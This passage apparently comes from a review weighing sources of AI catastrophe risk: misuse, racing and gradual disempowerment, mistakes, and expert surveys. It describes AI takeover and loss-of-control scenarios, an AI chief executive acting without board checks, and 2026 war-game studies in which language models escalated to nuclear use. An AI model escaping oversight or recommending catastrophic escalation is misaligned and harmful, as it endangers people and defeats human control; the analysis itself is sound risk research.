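Amodei's essay covers both kinds of misuse and compares them with the danger from AI systems themselves. He asks readers to imagine a new country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. He lists five worries for a national security adviser. The country might be hostile, terrorists might use its people, or a dictator or company might control it and use it to dominate the world. Even if it traded peacefully, it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, and the rapid changes that followed might destabilize the world in ways that are hard to foresee.

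He attaches no probabilities to these worries. He is clearest when comparing the two kinds of misuse, writing that we should worry about the seizure of power, "likely substantially more so" than about destruction by individuals and small groups. Misaligned AI is harder to place in his ranking. He calls it a real risk with a measurable probability, but disagrees that it is inevitable or even probable "from first principles". He thinks pessimists wrongly assume that a model will pursue one narrow goal by whatever means work, whereas Anthropic's research suggests that models take on a range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, though some of those personalities could still be destructive.

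Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, likes much of Amodei's essay but argues that it plays down the danger from autonomous AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay worries less than Amodei about bad actors because he thinks misalignment is so difficult to prevent. He adds that bad actors might become a problem immediately if somebody solved misalignment. Amodei also has a commercial interest in how these risks are ranked. He argues that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI, and this argument for continuing to build it is stronger if hostile governments are more dangerous than the AI systems themselves.

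In a later essay, Amodei suggests that biological risks may soon follow cyberattack risks, with autonomy risks shortly after. This concerns only the order in which the risks arrive, so the last could still be the largest.

### Whether enough people want mass death

Very few people want to kill millions of strangers, and those who do may not choose a biological weapon. Amodei considers this the best objection to his own argument about terrorism. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and might take months of patient work, which most disturbed individuals could not manage even with an AI guiding them. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people become able to carry one out. But he replies that the motive "only has to materialize once", and that ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, do put in long preparation.

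The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger has been growing. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also warns against building policy around very unlikely extreme cases. His first point is a good answer to anyone who presents AI as the next step in an established trend, but a weaker one to Amodei, who argues that AI would break a link between skill and restraint that has held until now.

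The lack of past attacks is consistent with very different levels of future risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have been able to cause a deadly epidemic for the past 30 years and none has done it. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking each year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no attack. At that rate, a million people would produce about ten attacks a year. If the yearly chance were instead one in a billion, a million people would produce about one attack in a thousand years. The 30 years without an attack favor the lower rate, but not strongly enough to rule out the higher one. The people with the ability during those years were also mostly trained specialists, who may be less inclined to attack than the people who would gain it through AI.

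Lack of motive is much less of an obstacle to coups. Bostrom distinguishes between destruction that only someone with very unusual values would choose and harm that ordinary people would cause for money or status, or out of fear. Many people want power, and some already hold positions from which they could try to take more.

### Whether defenders could stop them

States can arrest plotters, control dangerous materials and develop vaccines. The experts in Williams and colleagues' study thought that a few safeguards would remove most of the extra risk from AI-assisted epidemics. But the safeguards would have to cover every sufficiently capable model, including those of companies that don't want to pay for them. Amodei says that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that competition will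 tempt companies to drop them. A later section considers whether defense can keep up with attack more generally.

Bostrom thinks that partial measures, such as background checks and licensing, could reduce particular biological risks. But he thinks that being able to cope with any technology that let individuals kill hundreds of millions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Such a system would be very useful to a dictator. Amodei similarly warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Someone who takes the risks of both terrorism and a seizure of power seriously therefore cannot simply choose the strongest defense against terrorists, because it could make seizing power easier.

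A head of state or a general who attempts a coup already controls many of the forces that would normally stop one, and the head of an AI company may have better AI systems than the government. Other countries could still resist, if necessary by threatening nuclear retaliation. Amodei is not confident that this would work against a country with a large lead in AI, and there might never be a clear moment for a nuclear response to a takeover by surveillance and propaganda. He expects that only comparably powerful AI could counter the other tools of an AI-equipped autocracy. Whoever leads in AI might be hard to catch, since each generation of AI can help build the next.

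The balance of power that might restrain a misaligned AI system could also restrain a dictator who relies on AI. If several countries and companies have systems of similar ability, none can easily conquer the rest, which would be good protection against a world dictatorship. It would protect people inside each country less, because, as Amodei points out, several rival autocracies could each repress their own populations even if none overpowered the others.

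### Attacks that leave survivors and coups that last

Most terrorist attacks, including most epidemics that people might cause, would leave the great majority of humanity alive. How much this matters depends on whether risks are ranked by severity or by likelihood. In GovAI's model, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1%, which comes to nearly 10% over a decade. Some of these epidemics would kill fewer than a million people, but that chance is large enough to make terrorism a strong candidate for the most likely source of a catastrophe.

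Comparing expected deaths gives a very different result. In GovAI's model, the extra expected deaths come to 12,000 a year, the same number as from a yearly chance of about 1 in 670,000 of killing all eight billion people. Anyone who thinks misaligned AI is more likely than that to cause human extinction in a typical year should rank it above this kind of terrorism, unless they think the model greatly understates the chance of a far deadlier attack.

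As one reason to take such an attack seriously, Amodei cites a 2024 warning by prominent scientists about "mirror life", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. In the worst case, such organisms could destroy all life on Earth. Amodei acknowledges substantial scientific uncertainty about whether anyone could create them and what they would do. He also says that only an AI system far more capable than any that existed when he wrote could speed up their creation.

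A coup might kill few people and still do permanent damage. Past dictators have lost power because soldiers changed sides, the population rebelled or another country invaded. AI could make the first two much less likely, and a world government would have no foreign enemy. Even then, the regime could end if the ruler died or quarrelled with his allies. If the threshold for a catastrophe is a million deaths, a bloodless coup in one country would not count, but a permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe.

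Someone who counts only existential catastrophes will give most weight to the seizure of power, since few terrorist attacks would prevent humanity from recovering. To rank misuse first, that person has to think people are more likely to gain lasting control through AI than AI systems are to gain it for themselves. This is easier to believe if they expect alignment to succeed, because people would need obedient AI systems to take over, and such systems would not take over for themselves.

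## The case that competition and structural change account for most of the risk

Some researchers think the greatest danger comes from the pressures on companies and governments, regardless of which AI systems or people are involved. They think competition could push even careful people to build, trust and depend on AI faster than is safe. If one company held back, another would take its place, so shutting down a dangerous system or arresting a criminal would remove the danger only for a while.

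### How a race leads careful developers to cut precautions

Suppose two companies are about to finish equally powerful AI systems. Each can spend another year on safety tests or release its system now. In this invented example, winning the market is worth 100 points and losing it is worth nothing. If only one company skips the tests, it is sure to win. If both test or both skip, each has an even chance. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both companies test and 5% if either skips. The table shows the average result for a company that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 500 points and for one that counts it as a loss of 2,000.

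| What the companies do | Catastrophe costs 500 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 45 | 30 |
| It skips, its rival tests | 75 | 0 |
| It tests, its rival skips | −25 | −100 |
| Both skip | 25 | −50 |

A company in the first column does better by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. If both skip, each gets 25 points when it could have had 45. A company in the second column prefers to test if its rival is testing, but will skip if it expects its rival to skip. Two such companies could both stay careful if each could check on the other. Companies in the first column would also need a law or a penalty, because skipping would still be best for them even if they could check. Neither column includes the harm to everyone else, so both companies may accept more risk than the public would.

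In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch notes that companies in some industries have competed to raise safety standards. Buyers can reward a careful company if they can tell which products are safe, but they can't easily reward a developer for avoiding a rare catastrophe that has never happened.

### How AI could start a war that neither side wants

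An earlier section described how AI that could find hidden submarines and missiles might make nuclear deterrence less stable. Critch also describes a scenario he calls a "flash war". Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each hopes to deter an attack by threatening to annihilate the attacker. Both set their systems to retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions, falsely detects an attack, and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, officers make the final decision, but the faulty system gives them false information and they retaliate as instructed.

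In a hypothetical case where each country's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a false alarm that looks like a real attack, the chance of at least one such alarm in 30 years is about 6%. Officers who correctly dismissed nine alarms out of ten would cut the chance of war to about 0.6%. They would help much less if they had only a minute to decide, or if all their information came from the faulty system.

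Engineers could make the sensors more reliable, but Critch points out that the war also depends on each side's threat to destroy the other. A slower war would give people more chances to make peace, but he can still imagine one that kills everyone, with each side reluctantly building deadlier robots as both populations shrink.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who debated these stories with Critch, doubts that leaders would hand over such a decision completely and irreversibly to an incompetent system. He expects AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of war. Another participant replied that leaders might see a system perform well at many other tasks and wrongly assume it was good at this one. Competition with the other country would also discourage them from spending long checking.

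### How people lose leverage when machines do their work

Companies and governments have to take some notice of what people want because they need people's work. Staff can strike, taxpayers can withhold money, and soldiers can refuse orders. The previous section described how a coup plotter could use AI in place of soldiers, but people could also lose this leverage without anyone plotting to remove it.

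A company replaces some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors do the same to keep up. The remaining workers have less power to strike, since the company could replace them too. The government then collects less tax from wages and more from companies that own AI, which gives it more reason to listen to those companies. People can still vote, but politicians increasingly rely on AI for advice and administration, and voters have little leverage over them between elections. The economy may depend on these changes by the time most people want to reverse them.

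Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind of change could permanently disempower humanity, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. They expect machines to become more competitive than people at almost everything society needs, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. People would then lose influence over the economy, culture and government. As evidence, they point to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens.

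*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a more direct route, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. It suggests that much of the protection would have to come after AI was in wide use, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. A state income could keep people alive but would not restore their leverage. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could later cut the payments, and they could not strike in response.

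### Industries that no longer serve people

In Critch's "production web" story, this process ends in extinction. Technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and businesses that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, manufacturing and power begin trading mainly with one another. Within a few years they need neither human workers nor supplies from outside the web.

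At first people benefit, because the automated companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices, which makes harm hard to prove in court. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries follow or fall behind. Even company directors can no longer tell whether the businesses are serving people or just keeping them content. When people do see the danger, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies keep expanding until they have used up or destroyed the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

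Critch tells the story several times with different details. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same. He calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is at the front.

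In the discussion of the story in 2021, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity went extinct this century, and about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. By October 2024 he put the chance of extinction by about 2050 at about 85%. About 35% came from people losing control of one of the first few AI systems with general human-level ability, and the other 50% from a slower process in which industries stop needing people.

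Critch assigns four fifths of the 50%, or 40%, to the decade from 2030 to 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. A passage he quoted in the comments gives this figure as 44%, but another copy of the post has the correct 40%. He says the forecasts draw on years of research and private forecasting practice, but he doesn't derive them from a model that others could check. One commenter asked why extinction would happen slowly, since technology advanced enough to run an economy without people might give someone, or some AI system, a much quicker way to kill everyone.

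### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

In the production web, people lose control gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a sudden collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligence.

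Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and rival economic blocs have split world trade. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

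Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good explanation of how a collapse could become global, but a weaker one of why the survivors could never rebuild, which her claim about existential risk also requires.

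Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how likely their scenarios are. Kasirzadeh leaves open how much damage society could absorb before it collapsed. Loss of influence is also hard to measure, because people's incomes could rise while their control over companies and governments fell. Anyone who ranks these scenarios above misalignment or misuse therefore has to get the probabilities elsewhere, as Critch does by relying on his own judgment.

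In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or their privacy may organise, and governments may respond by restricting AI. He adds that people also act on what they expect, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. Resistance to AI could therefore begin long before the technology can replace most people. This resistance would not necessarily make the world safer, since Jedlička also expects that the struggle over AI could cause major disruption.

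### Whether people with obedient AI would stop it

If AI systems did what their owners wanted, it is hard to see why the owners would let themselves die, as Paul Christiano argued in reply to the production web scenario. An AI chief executive that served its shareholders would warn them that the company was heading for disaster. If food and oxygen ran short, AI systems working for people would put effort into securing both.

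Christiano also thinks that companies which spent something on human needs would lose ground only very slowly. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, spending the rest. He estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. The loss is even smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested. The second owner's wealth then grows by a factor of

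10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900

so the owner's share falls by a little under a third. Keeping people alive and comfortable would take a tiny part of such an economy, and Christiano concludes that competition alone is too weak to cause the disaster.

Shulman makes a similar argument about governments. A few powerful states control much of the world economy, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He thinks their leaders could and would force a slowdown if their AI advisers honestly told them that everyone, themselves included, was going to die. He compares this to nuclear powers avoiding destroying one another. He concedes that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thinks they probably wouldn't.

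Critch argues that people can see a danger and still fail to agree on how to stop it. He imagines a company whose board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check the AI's decisions. The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it, and antitrust law may make an agreement harder.

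Christiano considers a system clearly misaligned if it behaves well only when its owners can check it. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and considers such a system mostly aligned but becoming less so because its owners keep giving up control. They disagree partly about what "aligned" means and partly about what to do. Christiano would concentrate on making each system serve its owner, while Critch would work on ways for companies and countries to reach agreements. Commenters on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disagree in the same way. One says that nobody knows what to do even if the technical work fully succeeds. Another replies that this is exactly the sort of problem that would be solved by corrigibility, which roughly means that AI systems let people correct them or shut them down.

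Some people may not want to stop the process. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of humanity to accept an economy that gradually replaces people, and obedient AI would serve them just as well as it would serve anyone else. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. These are personal impressions, and people may not act on what they say in conversation. A commenter answered that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. If so, the harder task is to agree that the danger is real and on which policies would prevent it, and AI could help with both.

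Obedient AI would also help some people much more than others. The richest people's systems could find ways to multiply their wealth that nobody else could afford to try. Everyone else might have an honest AI adviser and understand that they were losing influence, but be unable to stop it. Christiano and Shulman therefore have a strong case that obedient AI would prevent an extinction almost nobody wanted, but a weaker one that it would protect most people from losing their say in how the world is run.

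### Whether structure is a source of its own

Most of these stories would count as something other than structural risk if one looked only at the immediate cause.

| Story | Immediate cause | Structural condition it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Race between developers | Whatever the untested system does or helps someone do | Careful companies lose the market |
| Flash war | A faulty warning (mistake) | Each side threatens to annihilate the other |
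| Kasirzadeh's collapse | A cyberattack on power grids (misuse) | Earlier disruptions have weakened society |
| Production web | Companies' AI systems stop serving people (misalignment, in Christiano's view) | Companies that keep checking their AI fall behind |
| Gradual disempowerment | No single event | Companies and governments stop needing people |

Gradual disempowerment is the strongest candidate for a separate source of risk, because it may involve no faulty system, attacker or decisive moment. In the other scenarios, competition or social change makes a mistake, misuse or misalignment more likely or more damaging. Competition or social change could still be the most important thing to address in those scenarios. Critch says that "accident" and his own structural label can both correctly describe the flash war, and that they suggest different ways of preventing it.

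In Critch's 2024 forecast, the share of risk due to structural change depends on how causes are counted. He attributes 50 of the 85 percentage points, or about 59% of the risk, to industries that stop needing people. The other 35 points cover any extinction that follows an early loss of control, even if automated industries later complete it. If, for illustration, half of those early losses would not have happened without a race between developers, then structure accounts for 67.5 of the 85 points, or about 79%, when we count every necessary cause. But Critch also thinks that people who welcome humanity's replacement would help drive the slower process in which industries stop needing people. If they deliberately used obedient AI to bring it about, much of the 50 points would count as misuse by immediate cause, and structure might account for very little of the risk.

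The forecast also implies that preventing every early loss of control would not be enough. Critch gives humanity a 65% chance of avoiding an early loss of control and a 15% chance of surviving to 2050, so about 77% of the futures that avoid early loss of control still end in extinction. If the same odds applied to futures saved by better alignment, preventing every early loss of control would reduce the total risk only from 85% to 77%. Preventing only the slower process would reduce it to 35%. Shulman would reject the assumption of equal odds because he expects people with honest, obedient AI to be much better at avoiding the later disaster too.

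## How much risk comes from mistakes, with no misaligned AI and no malicious user

An AI system with no goals of its own can still make a serious mistake while working for a well-meaning user. Most authors who compare the sources of AI risk rank such mistakes last, mainly because engineers have long experience of preventing errors and errors don't adapt to get around safeguards. The case for ranking mistakes higher depends on a few settings, above all nuclear weapons, where one error could kill more than a million people before anyone corrected it.

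### Why mistakes usually come last

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave mistakes out of their safety plan because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. They argue that ordinary engineering practices such as testing greatly reduce the risk when there is no adversary. They say these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though partly because their bar for severe harm is so high. They also expect defenses built to withstand an attacker to stop most mistakes.

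Safety checks protect better against mistakes than against an adversary. Suppose a company runs three independent checks, and each misses one dangerous error in 100. About one error in a million would get past all three. An attacker or a misaligned system could search for the rare action that passes every check, so the checks would offer much less protection. Even for mistakes, the one-in-a-million rate holds only if the checks are independent. If the company uses copies of one AI model both to do the work and to check it, an error that one copy overlooks will probably get past the others too, and the rate could be closer to one in 100.

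Shah and colleagues suggest four ways to reduce mistakes:

- Developers can make AI systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.
- Governments and companies can keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could do extreme harm.
- Engineers can add a "shield", which verifies that each action is safe before the system carries it out. One AI system for cooling data centers worked this way.
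- Companies can release a system in stages and raise the stakes only as they find and fix problems, as they have with self-driving cars.

A more capable AI system can still make poor decisions if it lacks information. Doctors, for example, often pass on important facts by talking to one another, so a system that sees only the digital records may miss them. People will also rely more on better systems. If a new system makes a tenth as many errors per decision but people give it a hundred times as many decisions, the total number of errors rises tenfold.

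Shah and colleagues say severe harm from a mistake is most plausible in scientific research and the military. In research, an AI system might invent something dangerous without recognizing the danger. They suggest that such a system might have developed mirror life, the synthetic organisms described in an earlier section, if scientists had not already warned about it. Testing is less useful here because nobody may know what to test for. In the military, the stakes are extreme, and competition may push a country to use a system despite the risk.

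### What could turn a mistake into a catastrophe

Most mistakes kill few people because somebody notices and stops them. Stopping a mistake is harder when an AI system can take actions nobody can undo, such as launching a missile, or when it acts faster than people can check. A mistake can also spread if one system's failure quickly sets off another's, or if many copies of a system share the same flaw.

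After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of how failures spread. He argued that some technologies will inevitably have accidents because of how they work, and he called these "normal accidents". Such systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not foresee. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure in one part spreads quickly to others and leaves little time to intervene.

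The Three Mile Island accident is hard to trace to a single cause, as Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) explain in *Viewpoint*. Several components interacted in a way that bypassed the safety measures. Small faults are common and usually harmless, but if a system runs for long enough, some of them will coincide. Bianchi and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI systems, which they describe as already highly complex and becoming more so.

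AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's summary of Perrow's book, contrasts his pessimism with high-reliability theory, which holds that well-run organisations can operate hazardous systems for long periods with very few accidents. Perrow's theory is also about accidents much smaller than a catastrophe as defined here. A *Book Review* of his work quotes his description of catastrophic potential, which begins with the ability to kill hundreds of people at once, and Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths. His theory is therefore a reason to expect accidents in complex AI systems, but not ones that kill a million people.

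A flaw shared by many AI systems can cause one catastrophe instead of many smaller accidents. Suppose 1,000 cities each use an AI system to run their water supply, and each system has a 1% chance per year of an error that kills 1,000 people. If the errors are independent, about ten cities have one in a typical year and about 10,000 people die. A year with a million deaths is practically impossible. If every city uses a copy of the same system and a single flaw makes all the copies fail together, each year has a 1% chance of a million deaths and a 99% chance of none. The average is 10,000 deaths a year in both cases.

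### How past software failures compare

Three well-known software failures involved high speed, tight coupling or a shared flaw. None depended on the kind of AI that companies are building now.

| Failure | What went wrong | Loss | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | In US regulators' account, a large automated sell order set off rapid selling by other traders and their programs | US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value | An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped prices to recover, mostly within the hour |
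| Knight Capital, August 2012 | The trading firm's staff failed to update one of eight servers, and old code on it sent out millions of unwanted orders | About $460 million in 45 minutes | Staff stopped the system, and a rival later bought the firm |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The security company sent customers a faulty update | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and the insurer Parametrix put direct losses at $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand |

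All three fall far short of a million deaths. The CrowdStrike outage grounded flights and delayed hospital treatment, but most of the damage was financial. The estimated loss was about a twentieth of the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues count as a catastrophe, although the estimate leaves out smaller companies and most of the world. Paper losses in the Flash Crash passed $100 billion, but only for minutes.

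These failures partly support DeepMind's argument. CrowdStrike would probably have caught its fault if it had first sent the update to a small group of customers, the kind of staged release that Shah and colleagues recommend. But staged release was already a familiar precaution in 2024, and CrowdStrike, a security company, did not use it for this update. The losses also stayed limited because people could halt trading, withdraw the update and restart the computers, so these failures are weak evidence about systems whose errors nobody could reverse.

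### Nuclear warning and command

Mistakes involving nuclear weapons are the most likely to become catastrophes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles.

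Petrov could not have launched a nuclear attack himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had called the warning genuine. But he judged it false using knowledge that was not built into the satellite system. An automated link between the satellites and the leadership would have passed on the alarm without that judgment. A modern AI system might be able to reason as Petrov did, but its operators would have to know that it would do so reliably in a situation they could test only in simulation.

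Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Even where leaders make the final decision, AI could influence the warnings they receive and the options they consider. Three studies published in 2026 tested how language models choose in imaginary crises. None asked a model to judge whether a warning was real, as Petrov had to, so they are better evidence about AI that advises leaders than about AI that assesses warnings.

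In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose from about 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Claude Sonnet 4 reached tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

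Payne also built mistakes into the games. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorized action. The opponent saw the action but not that it was an accident. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through an accident, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. An accident is much more dangerous when both sides are already close to war, so an adviser that tends to escalate could make other people's mistakes deadlier. But Payne set the accident rate himself, and two cases are too few to estimate how often real accidents would lead to war.

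Jensen and colleagues found that models were much less willing to use nuclear weapons. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, written by experts in international relations, and varied details such as which country the model was advising. The models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

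The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. A leader who asked once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. But consistency alone would not make the advice safe, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

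Small changes to the instructions can also affect a model's decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country on the last move of a game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win at once with no retaliation. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Most of the other models showed no such effect, and several launched almost every time in any language. If an army gave all its commanders the same model, they could all be exposed to a hidden weakness of this kind, as in the example of the water systems.

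The launch rates depend heavily on the exercise. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition Touchent tried, but chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios. Touchent made launching the winning move, told the model that its leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that left out options such as asking for more information. No human experts answered the same questions, so the results don't show whether the models would be worse advisers than people. Neither study estimates how often an AI system in real use would recommend a nuclear attack.

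If faulty AI advice led to a nuclear war, the immediate cause might be a leader's decision to launch. Someone who counts only immediate causes could therefore leave out the most plausible way for a mistake to kill millions of people.

### Whether AI will fail like other technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case that people can manage AI accidents outside the military. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. They argue that companies would have to show that a system works in less important tasks before anyone trusted it with critical ones. In their view, market pressure would often punish careless companies, and regulation could deal with cases where it did not. They point out that the self-driving car company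 Cruise lost its license and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly. They also show that a basic flaw can survive testing, so slow adoption helps only if someone measures how the system performs in use.

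Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb failures and keep working. Engineers can limit what each system can access, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers like those regulators added after the Flash Crash. Using AI from several suppliers would reduce the danger of a shared flaw. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they present investment in resilience as a less restrictive alternative to limiting AI before it has caused harm.

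They are less hopeful about having a person approve every action. They expect the person to start approving actions without checking them, or competitors to gain an advantage by skipping the approval. They prefer audits and monitoring that bring people in when something looks wrong. Approval without checking could also weaken governments' promises of human control over nuclear weapons, since a leader with minutes to decide may simply accept what the system recommends.

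*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still be unlike any earlier technology, though it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. If the objection is right, the success of safety engineering in other industries is weaker evidence that it will work for AI, but fail-safes and circuit breakers could still help. Narayanan and Kapoor's deliberate omission of military AI is a bigger gap in their case. They also concede that a company whose AI agent controlled almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, though they consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.

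Neither DeepMind nor Narayanan and Kapoor put a probability on a catastrophe from mistakes. Most civilian failures should cause well under a million deaths, because people can repair the damage and learn from it. Repair and learning offer much less protection against a nuclear war or the release of a deadly organism, so the risk from mistakes depends mainly on how much authority people give AI over nuclear weapons and deadly organisms. A later section reports how experts rate AI system failures, and another covers the 2026 incidents involving AI agents.

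## How surveyed experts and forecasters rank the sources

Few researchers have directly asked experts to rank the sources of AI catastrophe. Researchers have more often asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction by any route, which risks people worry about, or which risks deserve more money. Misalignment ranks first in some results and below other risks in others. Much of the difference comes from how the question was worded and who answered it.

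### How safety researchers divided up an AI catastrophe in 2020

The most direct comparison dates from August 2020, when a group of researchers wrote to 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organisations. The 75 who replied had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one responsible:

- One hostile AI system quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world.
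- Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and the systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a war between humans that would not otherwise have been catastrophic.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.

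The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". These are conditional shares, not absolute probabilities.

The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. That is more than the sum of the three scenarios' medians, which is possible because medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up to the median of the total. Suppose three people each give misaligned AI 50%, but each puts 40% on a different scenario and 5% on each of the other two. The median for each scenario is then 5%, so the medians add up to 15%, although everyone's total is 50%.

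The averages for the five scenarios were between 15% and 18%. The three misaligned AI scenarios add up to roughly 45% to 54%, and the war and misuse scenarios together add up to 30% to 36%. Misalignment ranks first, but it had three entries on the list while misuse had one. People who divide 100% among a list of options tend towards equal shares, so misuse might have scored higher if the organisers had listed terrorism and coups separately.

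Few respondents gave the scenarios equal shares. Almost all (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. For the single hostile system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their numbers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (completely certain).

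Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered the probability they gave to the scenario of a single hostile AI system. Some of that probability may have shifted to the other scenarios, most of which had become prominent only in the previous four years, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that respondents had come to find the single-system scenario implausible.

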